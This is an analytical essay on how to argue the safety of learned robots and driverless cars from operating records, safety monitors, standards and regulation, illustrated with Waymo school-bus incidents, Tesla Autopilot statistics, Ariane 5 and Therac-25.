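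Cars need a rule for moving traffic, because stopping in a lane can itself cause a crash. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a while it does so. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at no more than c. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. A separate checker can apply this rule to every movement that the learned planner proposes.

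The proof that the rear car will not hit the front one is simple, but it depends on those numbers. If b is 8 instead of 4, the distance falls to about 13 metres. A developer who wants the car to keep up with dense traffic has a reason to choose 8, but that value could be wrong on a wet road. The checker also relies on the sensors to locate the other car, so the proof does not rule out hitting a vehicle they missed.

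### False alarms

A protective layer can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, but they had chosen a bad sign of a fault and a response that could be dangerous at the worst moment.

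Littlewood and Rushby therefore count both missed dangers and false alarms in the risk, each multiplied by the harm it would do. For missed dangers, a 10⁻³ chance that the monitor is imperfect may be low enough, because the main system rarely creates a danger. The main system's reliability doesn't reduce the risk from false alarms. If those could do serious harm, the monitor might need a chance of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶ for that kind of fault, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong design for Flight 903.

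A fixed robot arm can usually respond safely and cheaply by stopping. That makes protective layers much more attractive for factory robots than for aircraft. But frequent false stops cost money, and operators may look for ways to switch the layer off. A legged robot may not have such a simple response, since cutting its power can make it fall.

### Robot standards and European law in 2025 and 2026

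In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, replacing those of 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete application, including its tools and surroundings. The new edition adds the rules on shared workspaces from ISO/TS 15066 and gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions. Manufacturers can use it to argue that a robot is safe without proving that its motion planner is safe.

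These standards usually express the required reliability of a safety function as dangerous failures per hour rather than per demand. This makes sense for a layer that breaks down and stays broken. If people often come near the robot, the next one may be hurt, so the harm rate can be nearly as high as the breakdown rate, however reliable the layer was on earlier demands. Frequent self-tests help by finding the breakdown before the next person approaches, but they do not help when a working sensor cannot recognise a person in an unusual position. A learned detector therefore needs evidence about missed detections as well as a reliable chip.

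Rules for newer machines are less complete. ISO is still developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. In 2024, ISO and its sister body IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, but it contains guidance rather than requirements. They are preparing a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has stricter rules for a learned safety function than for a learned policy that only chooses a robot's movements. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. Manufacturers must have an outside body assess these products, even if they follow the relevant standards. When the system is built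 into a machine, the category covers only that system.

The regulation also says that self-evolving control systems with some autonomy must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. It is not entirely clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network whose weights the manufacturer fixes before sale. Even so, manufacturers have a clear incentive to keep learned components out of the safety function and put a conventional layer around them.

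### One vendor's platform

Some suppliers are now putting machine learning into the protective layer itself. NVIDIA, the US chip maker, sells a platform called Halos for Robotics. According to the company, the main processor runs the AI software, while a separate section of the chip, the "safety island", has its own power, clock and connections and is capable of meeting the third IEC 61508 level. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the platform in its system for detecting people.

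NVIDIA's main example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors tend to misclassify the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Halos adds cameras around the loading area. AI software detects people and vehicles in the images and reports events, such as a worker entering the area, to a simple decision program on the safety island. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. When a worker enters, the program switches the system back on.

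Another monitor checks the cameras and the AI software. If a light fails, steam covers a lens, or the pictures no longer resemble the training data, the monitor raises an alert and the onboard safety system resumes. This is close to Simplex, with the forklift's original protection as the fallback. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept, and NVIDIA concludes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension".

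The arrangement may well be safer than having staff disable a troublesome sensor by hand. But while the onboard system is off, a worker's safety depends on a learned detector. The safety island's high rating covers the computer that receives the detector's reports and does not measure how often the detector misses someone. NVIDIA's account does not include a miss rate.

A buyer should use the demand rate to work out what miss rate to ask for. Suppose a worker enters the area once in every hour of muted operation, and one missed entry in 100 leads to a serious injury. To keep serious injuries to one per million muted hours, the cameras and their monitor together could miss no more than one entry in 10,000. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 realistic entries without a miss, across the full range of lighting, clothing and postures expected in the warehouse.

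## Whether hours from different sites and conditions can be added together

The warehouse fleet and the driverless taxis reach useful totals only because their records combine exposure from many places. This *pooling* gives an hour on a fenced factory floor the same weight as an hour in a crowded station. A *stratum* is a part of the pooled record in which the site, system version and conditions are alike. How much pooling can mislead depends on how the strata differ and where the system will be used next.

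### What a pooled rate measures

If stratum i contributes Tᵢ hours and has hazard rate λᵢ, the expected number of events in the whole record is the sum of all the λᵢTᵢ. Dividing by the total hours gives the pooled rate:

pooled rate = ΣλᵢTᵢ / ΣTᵢ

The pooled rate is an average of the separate rates, weighted by exposure. If no failures have occurred, the rule of three gives a correct upper bound on that average, however much the separate rates differ.

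Suppose a robot maker's robots have run for 3 million hours without a serious injury, just enough to show that they meet the target of one per million hours. They spent 90 per cent of those hours on closed factory floors, 9 per cent on mixed floors where people also work, and 1 per cent in public spaces such as shops and stations.

| Conditions | Clean hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
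| All together | 3,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Closed factory floors | 2,700,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed floors | 270,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Public spaces | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The bound for public spaces is 100 times the pooled one. If a railway company ran 100 of these robots in its stations for 16 hours a day, the pooled bound would suggest at most 0.6 serious injuries a year, while the bound from the public hours alone would allow up to 58. The robots may well be far safer than that, but 30,000 hours are too few to show it.

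### Moving to a different mix

Most buyers will have some mixture of conditions, so they need a bound for their own mix. At 95 per cent confidence, the clean record supports one inequality:

ΣλᵢTᵢ ≤ 3

A new deployment that spends a share vᵢ of its hours in stratum i has the hazard rate Σvᵢλᵢ. To find the worst case, think of the 3 as a budget of expected events. Each unit of budget spent on stratum i adds vᵢ/Tᵢ to the new rate, so the highest possible rate comes from spending the whole budget where vᵢ/Tᵢ is largest:

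worst rate compatible with the record = 3 × max(vᵢ/Tᵢ)

| New mix (closed / mixed / public) | Worst rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1%, as in the record | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 85% / 10% / 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

When the mix of conditions changes, the pooled bound grows by the same factor as the share that grows most in proportion. Raising the public share from 1 to 5 per cent therefore multiplies the bound by five, even though the two mixes look much alike.

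The formula also shows where more testing would help. To lower the bound for the 50/30/20 mix to one injury per million hours, the maker needs 1.5 million injury-free hours on closed floors, 900,000 on mixed floors and 600,000 in public. It already has enough closed-floor hours but needs 630,000 more on mixed floors and 570,000 more in public. Another 10 million hours on closed floors would not lower the bound.

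Pooling is sound if the future mix of sites and conditions matches the past one, or if engineers can show that the hazard rates are alike. It also helps to know a limit on how much the rates differ. If engineers can show that public spaces are at most ten times as dangerous as closed floors, ten failure-free hours on a closed floor count as at least one in public. The 2.7 million factory hours then add 270,000 to the 30,000 public ones, and the upper bound on the public hazard rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

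Ladkin and Littlewood would accept much less pooling than this, because they require past and future inputs to match exactly. For an operating system, they treat everything the software receives between start-up and shut-down as a single input, and the same sequence almost never occurs twice. Applied literally, their rule would disqualify nearly every operating record, including those of cars. Anyone who uses a record anyway is assuming that the differences within each stratum don't affect the hazard, and only knowledge of the system can justify that assumption. In their maintenance-mode example, the condition that matters is missing from the old record, so Tᵢ is zero and the formula gives no finite bound.

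### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way on 4 June 1996, when it veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement reused software from Ariane 4. One line converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed for the same reason.

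The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, reported that the developers had protected some conversions against such errors but not this one, because they believed the value was physically limited or had a large margin, which was true of Ariane 4. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

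The software's record on Ariane 4 was a good guide to further Ariane 4 flights but not to Ariane 5, because this failure could not happen on Ariane 4's trajectory and was certain on Ariane 5's. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have changed the risk to Ariane 5. After the accident, simulations with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory reproduced the failure, so a single realistic simulated flight could have revealed it beforehand.

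### Why a clean record cannot show that sites are alike

A robot maker might hope that the clean record itself shows the strata to be alike, since none of them has had an injury. It can't. The chance of a record with no events is

exp(−ΣλᵢTᵢ)

and this depends only on the total number of expected events, not on where they would occur. If the robots have a rate of 10⁻⁶ everywhere, the 3 million hours should produce three injuries. If they are perfectly safe on factory floors but have a rate of 10⁻⁴ in public, the expected number is also three. Both possibilities give a clean record 5 per cent of the time, so the clean record is no evidence for either over the other.

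Comparing event rates between sites requires recorded events. The usual method is a chi-squared test, which compares each site's event count with the count expected if all sites had the same rate. Waymo publishes enough data to try this for crashes with a reported injury.

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Expected at one common rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 | 62 |
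| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 55 | 56 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 | 45 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 | 14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 | 6 |

If the true rates were equal, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so the test gives no strong reason against pooling the cities. It doesn't prove that the rates are equal either, because the observed rate in Los Angeles is about 50 per cent higher than in Phoenix and some of that gap could be real. The test is nearly useless for serious injuries, because Waymo has had one such crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, which would fit almost any pattern of rates.

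### Borrowing hours from similar sites

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between treating all sites as identical and treating each one alone. Nuclear engineers have long used it for pumps, valves and emergency generators. A single plant has few failures of any one component, but a simple industry total would hide the plants that maintain their equipment badly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 handbook on parameter estimation therefore has analysts check whether plants differ, and model the variation if they do.

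The model they use is *hierarchical*, meaning that it has two levels. Each plant has its own failure rate, and the plants' rates follow a distribution that describes the whole industry. Analysts often choose a gamma distribution with a shape α, which is small if plants differ greatly, and a second parameter β, measured in hours. The industry average is α/β. After x failures in T hours at one plant, the estimate of its rate becomes

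(α + x) / (β + T)

Data from the rest of the industry therefore count as α extra failures in β extra hours. The next table shows this for an imaginary pump with an industry average of one failure per 100,000 hours, α = 0.5 and β = 50,000 hours.

| Plant's own record | Estimate from its own record | Partially pooled estimate | 95% upper limit, partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hours yet | none | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
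| 50,000 hours, no failures | 0 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50,000 hours, two failures | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rule of three, applied only to the hours of the plant with no failures, gives an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵. Data from other plants cut that limit by about two-thirds. They also give a usable estimate for a new plant before it has run, but its upper limit is nearly four times the industry average because it might be one of the worse plants.

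Robot makers would find this harder for serious injuries. Analysts estimate α from how unevenly failures fall across plants, and if no site has had a failure, there is no unevenness to measure. US nuclear analysts have used a default shape of 0.5 when their data were too sparse, which is a reasonable convention but still a judgement. The method also assumes that, before looking at the data, there is no reason to expect one site to be worse than another. This could be true of twenty similar warehouses but not of a closed factory and a railway station, so a hierarchical model that grouped those two together would count the factory's hours as evidence about the station without justification.

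### What variation costs

Variation between sites also raises the number of hours needed to make a claim about sites outside the record. The bound 3/T still holds for the average over the sites where the robots worked. But a manufacturer usually wants a claim that covers all the sites where it might sell the robots, and its first customers may happen to have had easy sites.

Suppose that site rates follow a gamma distribution with average λ and shape α, and that each of n sites runs for t hours. The chance that none has an event is

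(1 + λt/α)^(−nα)

Setting this to 0.05 gives the total hours, nt, needed to bound the average at 95 per cent confidence:

nt = nα(20^(1/(nα)) − 1) / λ

With 20 sites and a shape parameter of 0.1, the number of failure-free hours needed is about 6.9/λ, more than twice the usual 3/λ. For a target of one serious injury per million hours, the manufacturer needs about 6.9 million failure-free hours instead of 3 million.

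| Number of sites | Shape 1 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1/λ | 5.8/λ | 200/λ |
| 20 | 3.2/λ | 3.5/λ | 6.9/λ |
| 100 | 3.0/λ | 3.1/λ | 3.5/λ |

A shape of 0.1 means that rates vary extremely between sites. Just over half of all sites have less than a hundredth of the average rate, while about one in 40 has more than ten times the average. Those few bad sites cause much of the harm, and a sample of 20 sites has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. Running the same 20 sites for longer is then an inefficient way to learn about the rest. Spreading the hours over 100 sites would reduce the number required almost to the usual figure.

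The calculation assumes the shape is known, but a record with no failures doesn't show what it is. A manufacturer that expects its customers' sites to be much alike will choose a shape near 1 and lose very little, but it should be able to justify that choice.

### Stopped school buses

Some of the worst strata are situations that occur briefly at every site. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. A car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated the software in November and formally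 recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The federal regulator had opened an investigation in October after a news report of one incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Large mileages are usually cited as evidence that a system is safe, but NHTSA concluded from this one that there had likely been earlier incidents.

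*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools nine by late January 2026. That is roughly one incident per million miles driven since September. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*), so they did not appear in the injury figures, which stayed far better than those of human drivers.

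Driving near school buses is a tiny part of the record. Waymo's chief safety officer told a television station that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as Blad also reports. If that means 2,000 a week and each lasts half a minute, the cars spend about 0.02 per cent of their driving time near school buses. At 25 miles per hour, 100 million miles is 4 million hours of driving, of which only about 830 would be near school buses. Even if nobody had ever been harmed during those 830 hours, the upper bound on the hourly rate of harm near school buses would be almost 5,000 times as high as the bound from an equally clean record over all 4 million.

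The natural unit of exposure here is an encounter with a stopped school bus, rather than an hour or a mile. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles had had. Without that number, we can't tell whether the cars did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo told Lung and Carlson it was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. The safety engineer Koopman argues the opposite in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymos in Austin, or 12 per cent, with violations by roughly 1 per cent of local human drivers.

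Koopman's comparison is per car, and a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles give about 1,000 miles per car per week, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230. Adjusting for mileage reduces the twelvefold gap to about threefold. The remaining gap could be real, or it could be because taxis spend more of their time on streets with school buses.

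A later incident shows how hard the comparison is. On 12 January 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. The immediate cause of the Waymo's failure was different from the fault in the recall report, so repairing that fault could not by itself make the whole stratum safe.

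Koopman draws from this case the general rule that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each specific situation, and should stay out of situations where it isn't. Averages over all driving can't show that a robotaxi meets this rule. A crash record can't show it for every situation anyone can name either, because dividing the miles among narrower and narrower situations eventually leaves almost none in each. But compliance can be tested for clear, frequent violations like this one. By the rule of three, 3,000 observed encounters without a violation would show that the cars fail to stop less than once in 1,000 times. If Waymo meets thousands of buses a week, and enough of them have stopped to load or unload, it could collect that evidence within weeks.

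In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the eight months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car.

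Waymo's good results on surface streets are weak evidence of how its cars will handle motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so a thousand trips past one site are weaker evidence than a thousand trips past different ones.

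### Tesla and the national average

Comparing pooled rates can also mislead. Tesla has for years published how many miles its cars travel per crash with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.29 million miles without it. It gave the US average as one per 670,000 miles.

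Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. To see how much this could matter, suppose human drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and do a third of their driving on motorways. Their average is 1.5 per million, or one per 667,000 miles, close to the national figure. Now suppose an assistance system has no effect on safety, but people do 90 per cent of their assisted driving on motorways.

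| | Motorways | Other roads | All roads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| System with no effect | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| System that raises crash rates by half | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

The useless system appears to more than halve the crash rate. Even the harmful one, which is worse on both kinds of road, looks about a third safer than the national average.

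These invented rates explain only part of Tesla's more than tenfold advantage. The two sources may also define a crash differently, Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners are not average drivers. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven without it removes much of the difference between vehicles, but not the difference between roads. It also adds a bias, because drivers tend to switch the system off or take over when conditions get difficult. Autopilot may still prevent crashes, but we can't tell how many from Tesla's averages.

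### Benchmarks matched to the roads

Fleet operators can address the Tesla problem well by comparing their cars with human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's overall human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is an average of the rates in its five cities, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each. The benchmark would be about half as high if Waymo had driven only in Phoenix, and nearly twice as high if it had driven only in San Francisco. Because rates vary so much by location, Waymo advises against using the national average and also adjusts for different parts of each county.

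Matching by place removes most of the error that road mix can cause, but some conditions remain unmatched. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the official mileage data give only annual averages, so Waymo cannot correct for the time of day. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and the taxis look slightly worse than they are, while a smaller share would make them look better than they are.

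Waymo also defends pooling its software releases and cities by saying that smaller groups give less statistical power. It adds that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers. This is a fair defence for Waymo's question of whether its service has reduced crashes overall. But a service can reduce crashes overall and still be dangerous in some rare situation. Suppose that one of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers would have involved a stopped school bus, and that Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there. The nine extra crashes would lower the overall reduction from 82 per cent to 81.

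A matched benchmark also cannot make up for hours that the fleet hasn't driven. None of the five cities has much snow, so both sides of the comparison include little driving in snow. Police records from a colder city would give the human crash rate in winter, but Waymo would still need its own winter miles for comparison.

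## Whether hours survive a change of build, and whether copies count separately

Fleet records usually mix software versions as well as places. A *build* is one fixed combination of hardware, software and trained weights. The rule of three assumes that a single build produced the whole record. If every update creates a new system with its own hazard rate, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero with each update.

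If a fleet of robots works 3 million hours in a year without a serious injury, the upper bound on the rate of serious injuries is one per million hours. If the maker releases a new build every two weeks, each build runs for only about 115,000 hours, and the bound for any single build is 26 times higher.

| Releases per year | Hours per build | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
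| 4 | 750,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 26 | 115,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 52 | 58,000 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

These bounds apply on a build's last day. They are twice as high halfway through its life, and at release there is no bound. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. A fleet that has done better than human drivers could lose that advantage if the next update introduces a major safety problem.

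The yearly total still bounds the average hazard rate of the 26 builds. To extend the bound to future builds, an analyst can assume that rates vary among builds much as they do among sites. Even if builds varied as much as the most uneven sites in the earlier example (a shape of 0.1), 3 million failure-free hours would put the average below 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That bound might satisfy an insurer that covers the fleet for a year. But the risk to a worker beside the robot this week depends on the current build, and with such uneven rates, about one build in 40 is more than ten times as dangerous as the average. A company that makes 26 releases a year would have nearly an even chance of releasing at least one such build.

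### Why retraining can change behaviour anywhere

Programmers who edit the code for docking with a charger can often show which other functions use the edited lines. Hours logged before the edit are still good evidence about functions that don't use those lines, unless the edit affects shared memory or timing.

A learned policy has no such boundary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on new examples, but the same weights also determine what the policy does in other situations. This is easiest to see in a model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. One training step on an example x, with step size η and error e, adds ηex to the weights. The output for a different input x′ then changes by

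ηe(x · x′)

where x · x′ multiplies the matching features of the two inputs and adds the products. If features can't be negative, the change is zero only when the two inputs have no feature in common. Large networks are more complicated, but their situations share weights too. Training on pictures of people carrying boxes could change how a robot responds to someone kneeling, even if nobody kneels in the new pictures.

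Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated car to look for harmful side effects of training. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor with laser sensors could brake if it detected an obstacle. They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version on the same routes until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the crashes with the monitor free to brake during the last two seconds.

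In an experiment with a simulated car driven by a neural network and protected by a safety monitor, further training could make the network safer on its own but the whole car less safe. This can happen if the network learns to avoid the dangers that the monitor handles well but still runs into those that the monitor handles badly. Suppose a network would cause ten crashes over some distance and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of them, leaving one. If retraining reduces the ten to four but the monitor now prevents only 70 per cent, 1.2 crashes remain. The simulated car was primitive and its network was early in training, so the experiment shows that such regressions are possible but doesn't measure how common they are in products.

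If Waymo is right that a software release caused its school-bus failures, the 100 million miles its fleet had completed by July 2025 could not have revealed the fault, because it did not exist yet.

### A new build that is probably no worse

Engineers usually release an update because they think it is an improvement, so discarding all the earlier hours seems wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) defend this view in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say that it rarely does. The earlier hours are therefore still relevant, though a little less than before, and it is hard to work out how much less.

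*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how evidence about an old system carries over to its replacement when the system acts on demand. It assumes an assessor who knows a lot about the old system and has confidence c that the new one fails no more often, then applies conservative Bayesian inference.

If the old system's failure probability is exactly p, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

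1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new one is an improvement. Before any testing, the new system's chance of failing on a demand could be as high as about 10 per cent, because the least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt on a system that always fails. A few failure-free tests rule out such a system. In the next table, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000.

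| Clean demands on the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability, 90% sure it is no worse | The same, 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Ten clean demands produce most of the reduction in the figure, which helps anyone who only needs the new system to be about as good as the old one. But the figure never falls below one in 1,000, however many clean demands follow. The assessor has said only that the old system's failure probability is no higher than one in 1,000 and that the new system is no worse than the old, so the least favourable prior sets both at exactly one in 1,000. After 10,000 clean demands, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 from the new system's record alone, and the old system no longer helps.

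The floor on the worst-case failure probability disappears if the old system might have been free of faults. With a 50 per cent chance that it was, and 90 per cent confidence that the new system is better, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst-case probability down to about 4 in 100,000. This could help with a simple shutdown circuit, but it would hardly help with a learned policy.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, which seems cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one example, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean demands on the new system, this shortcut gives about 0.9 in 100,000, while the true worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The gap arises because an improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. A terrible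 system would probably have failed during the tests, but a mediocre one can pass many of them, so the clean tests are weaker evidence than the shortcut assumes.

### How much of the old record survives

The wording of the improvement claim matters. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, distinguish two versions. The weaker is that developers built the new system by a better method, and systems built that way are usually no worse than older ones. The stronger is that the new system is probably no worse than this particular old system, however good the old one was. Adding an independent safety channel to an existing design can justify the stronger claim.

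Under the weaker claim, that the new system comes from a generally better method, a longer clean record for the old system can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In one example, confidence rises until about 500 million clean demands, then falls. A record that long suggests that the old system was exceptionally good, so the new one could easily be worse despite the better method. For rare hazards, a retrained policy's better results on a test suite probably support only the weaker claim, because the suite may contain few of the situations in which the old policy happened to be excellent.

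The stronger claim avoids this problem but still has a limit. On release day, the worst-case confidence that the new build meets the target is only the assessor's confidence in the improvement. This is true even if the old record is endless and the developers were aiming far below the target rate, because the old record does not show whether the update went wrong. After release, the new build's own clean hours raise that confidence as they would for a single system with the same prior. Starting from 90 per cent, the new build needs 750,000 clean hours to reach 95 per cent for a target of one injury per million hours. A fleet that changes builds every fortnight runs each one for 115,000 hours, which raises the confidence from 90 to 91 per cent before the next update.

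Small doubts about each update also add up. If each of 26 releases has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the robot more dangerous, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one did. A maker that relies on last year's record therefore needs much more than 99 per cent confidence in each update, or enough new evidence to detect the bad ones.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives an example of how much evidence from one setting counts in another. The software stays fixed while a car moves from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they raise the worst-case confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. Further winter driving adds less and less, so an assessor can't count every old hour as 12 per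 cent of a new one. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Proven in use

Engineers call a safety claim based on past operation a "proven in use" argument. Salako and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, the robot fleet with fortnightly releases could not support even the standard's lowest safety integrity level at 95 per cent confidence, because that takes 300,000 failure-free hours and no build accumulates that many before the next release.

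ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is slightly more flexible because it also allows a product that has a very high degree of commonality with one already in service, provided that engineers analyse the differences. The standard sorts safety requirements into four levels, from A to D, and for each level it limits the rate of incidents in the field that could have threatened safety.

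| ISO 26262 level | Limit on incidents per hour | Clean hours required | 95% upper bound from those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The required hours are 1.2 divided by the limit, which corresponds to 70 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent, level D would need 3 billion hours instead of 1.2 billion. Three million cars that each run for 400 hours a year could accumulate 1.2 billion hours in one year, so a widely used component can meet the rule if its maker does not change it during that year.

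Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and announce that their software is good for a certain IEC 61508 level. They say this generally won't work. According to the standard's annex on the subject, only people competent in statistics should use its methods, yet the annex contains less than a basic statistics course. Ladkin and Littlewood also find it odd that IEC 61508 gives safety functions a reliability target but doesn't require developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

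One easily overlooked condition in Ladkin and Littlewood is that the record must include every software failure, even those hidden by another failure or another part of the system. Suppose a mechanical interlock catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous software errors. If the machine runs for T hours without harming anyone, the bound on the rate of harm is 3/T, but the bound on the rate of dangerous software errors is 3,000/T. For a design without the interlock, 3 million harmless hours with it support only the same bound as 3,000 harmless hours without it.

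### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents in 1993.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out many of those hardware protections and relied on software instead. AECL excluded remaining software errors from its 1983 safety analysis, partly on the grounds that testing and use had already reduced them.

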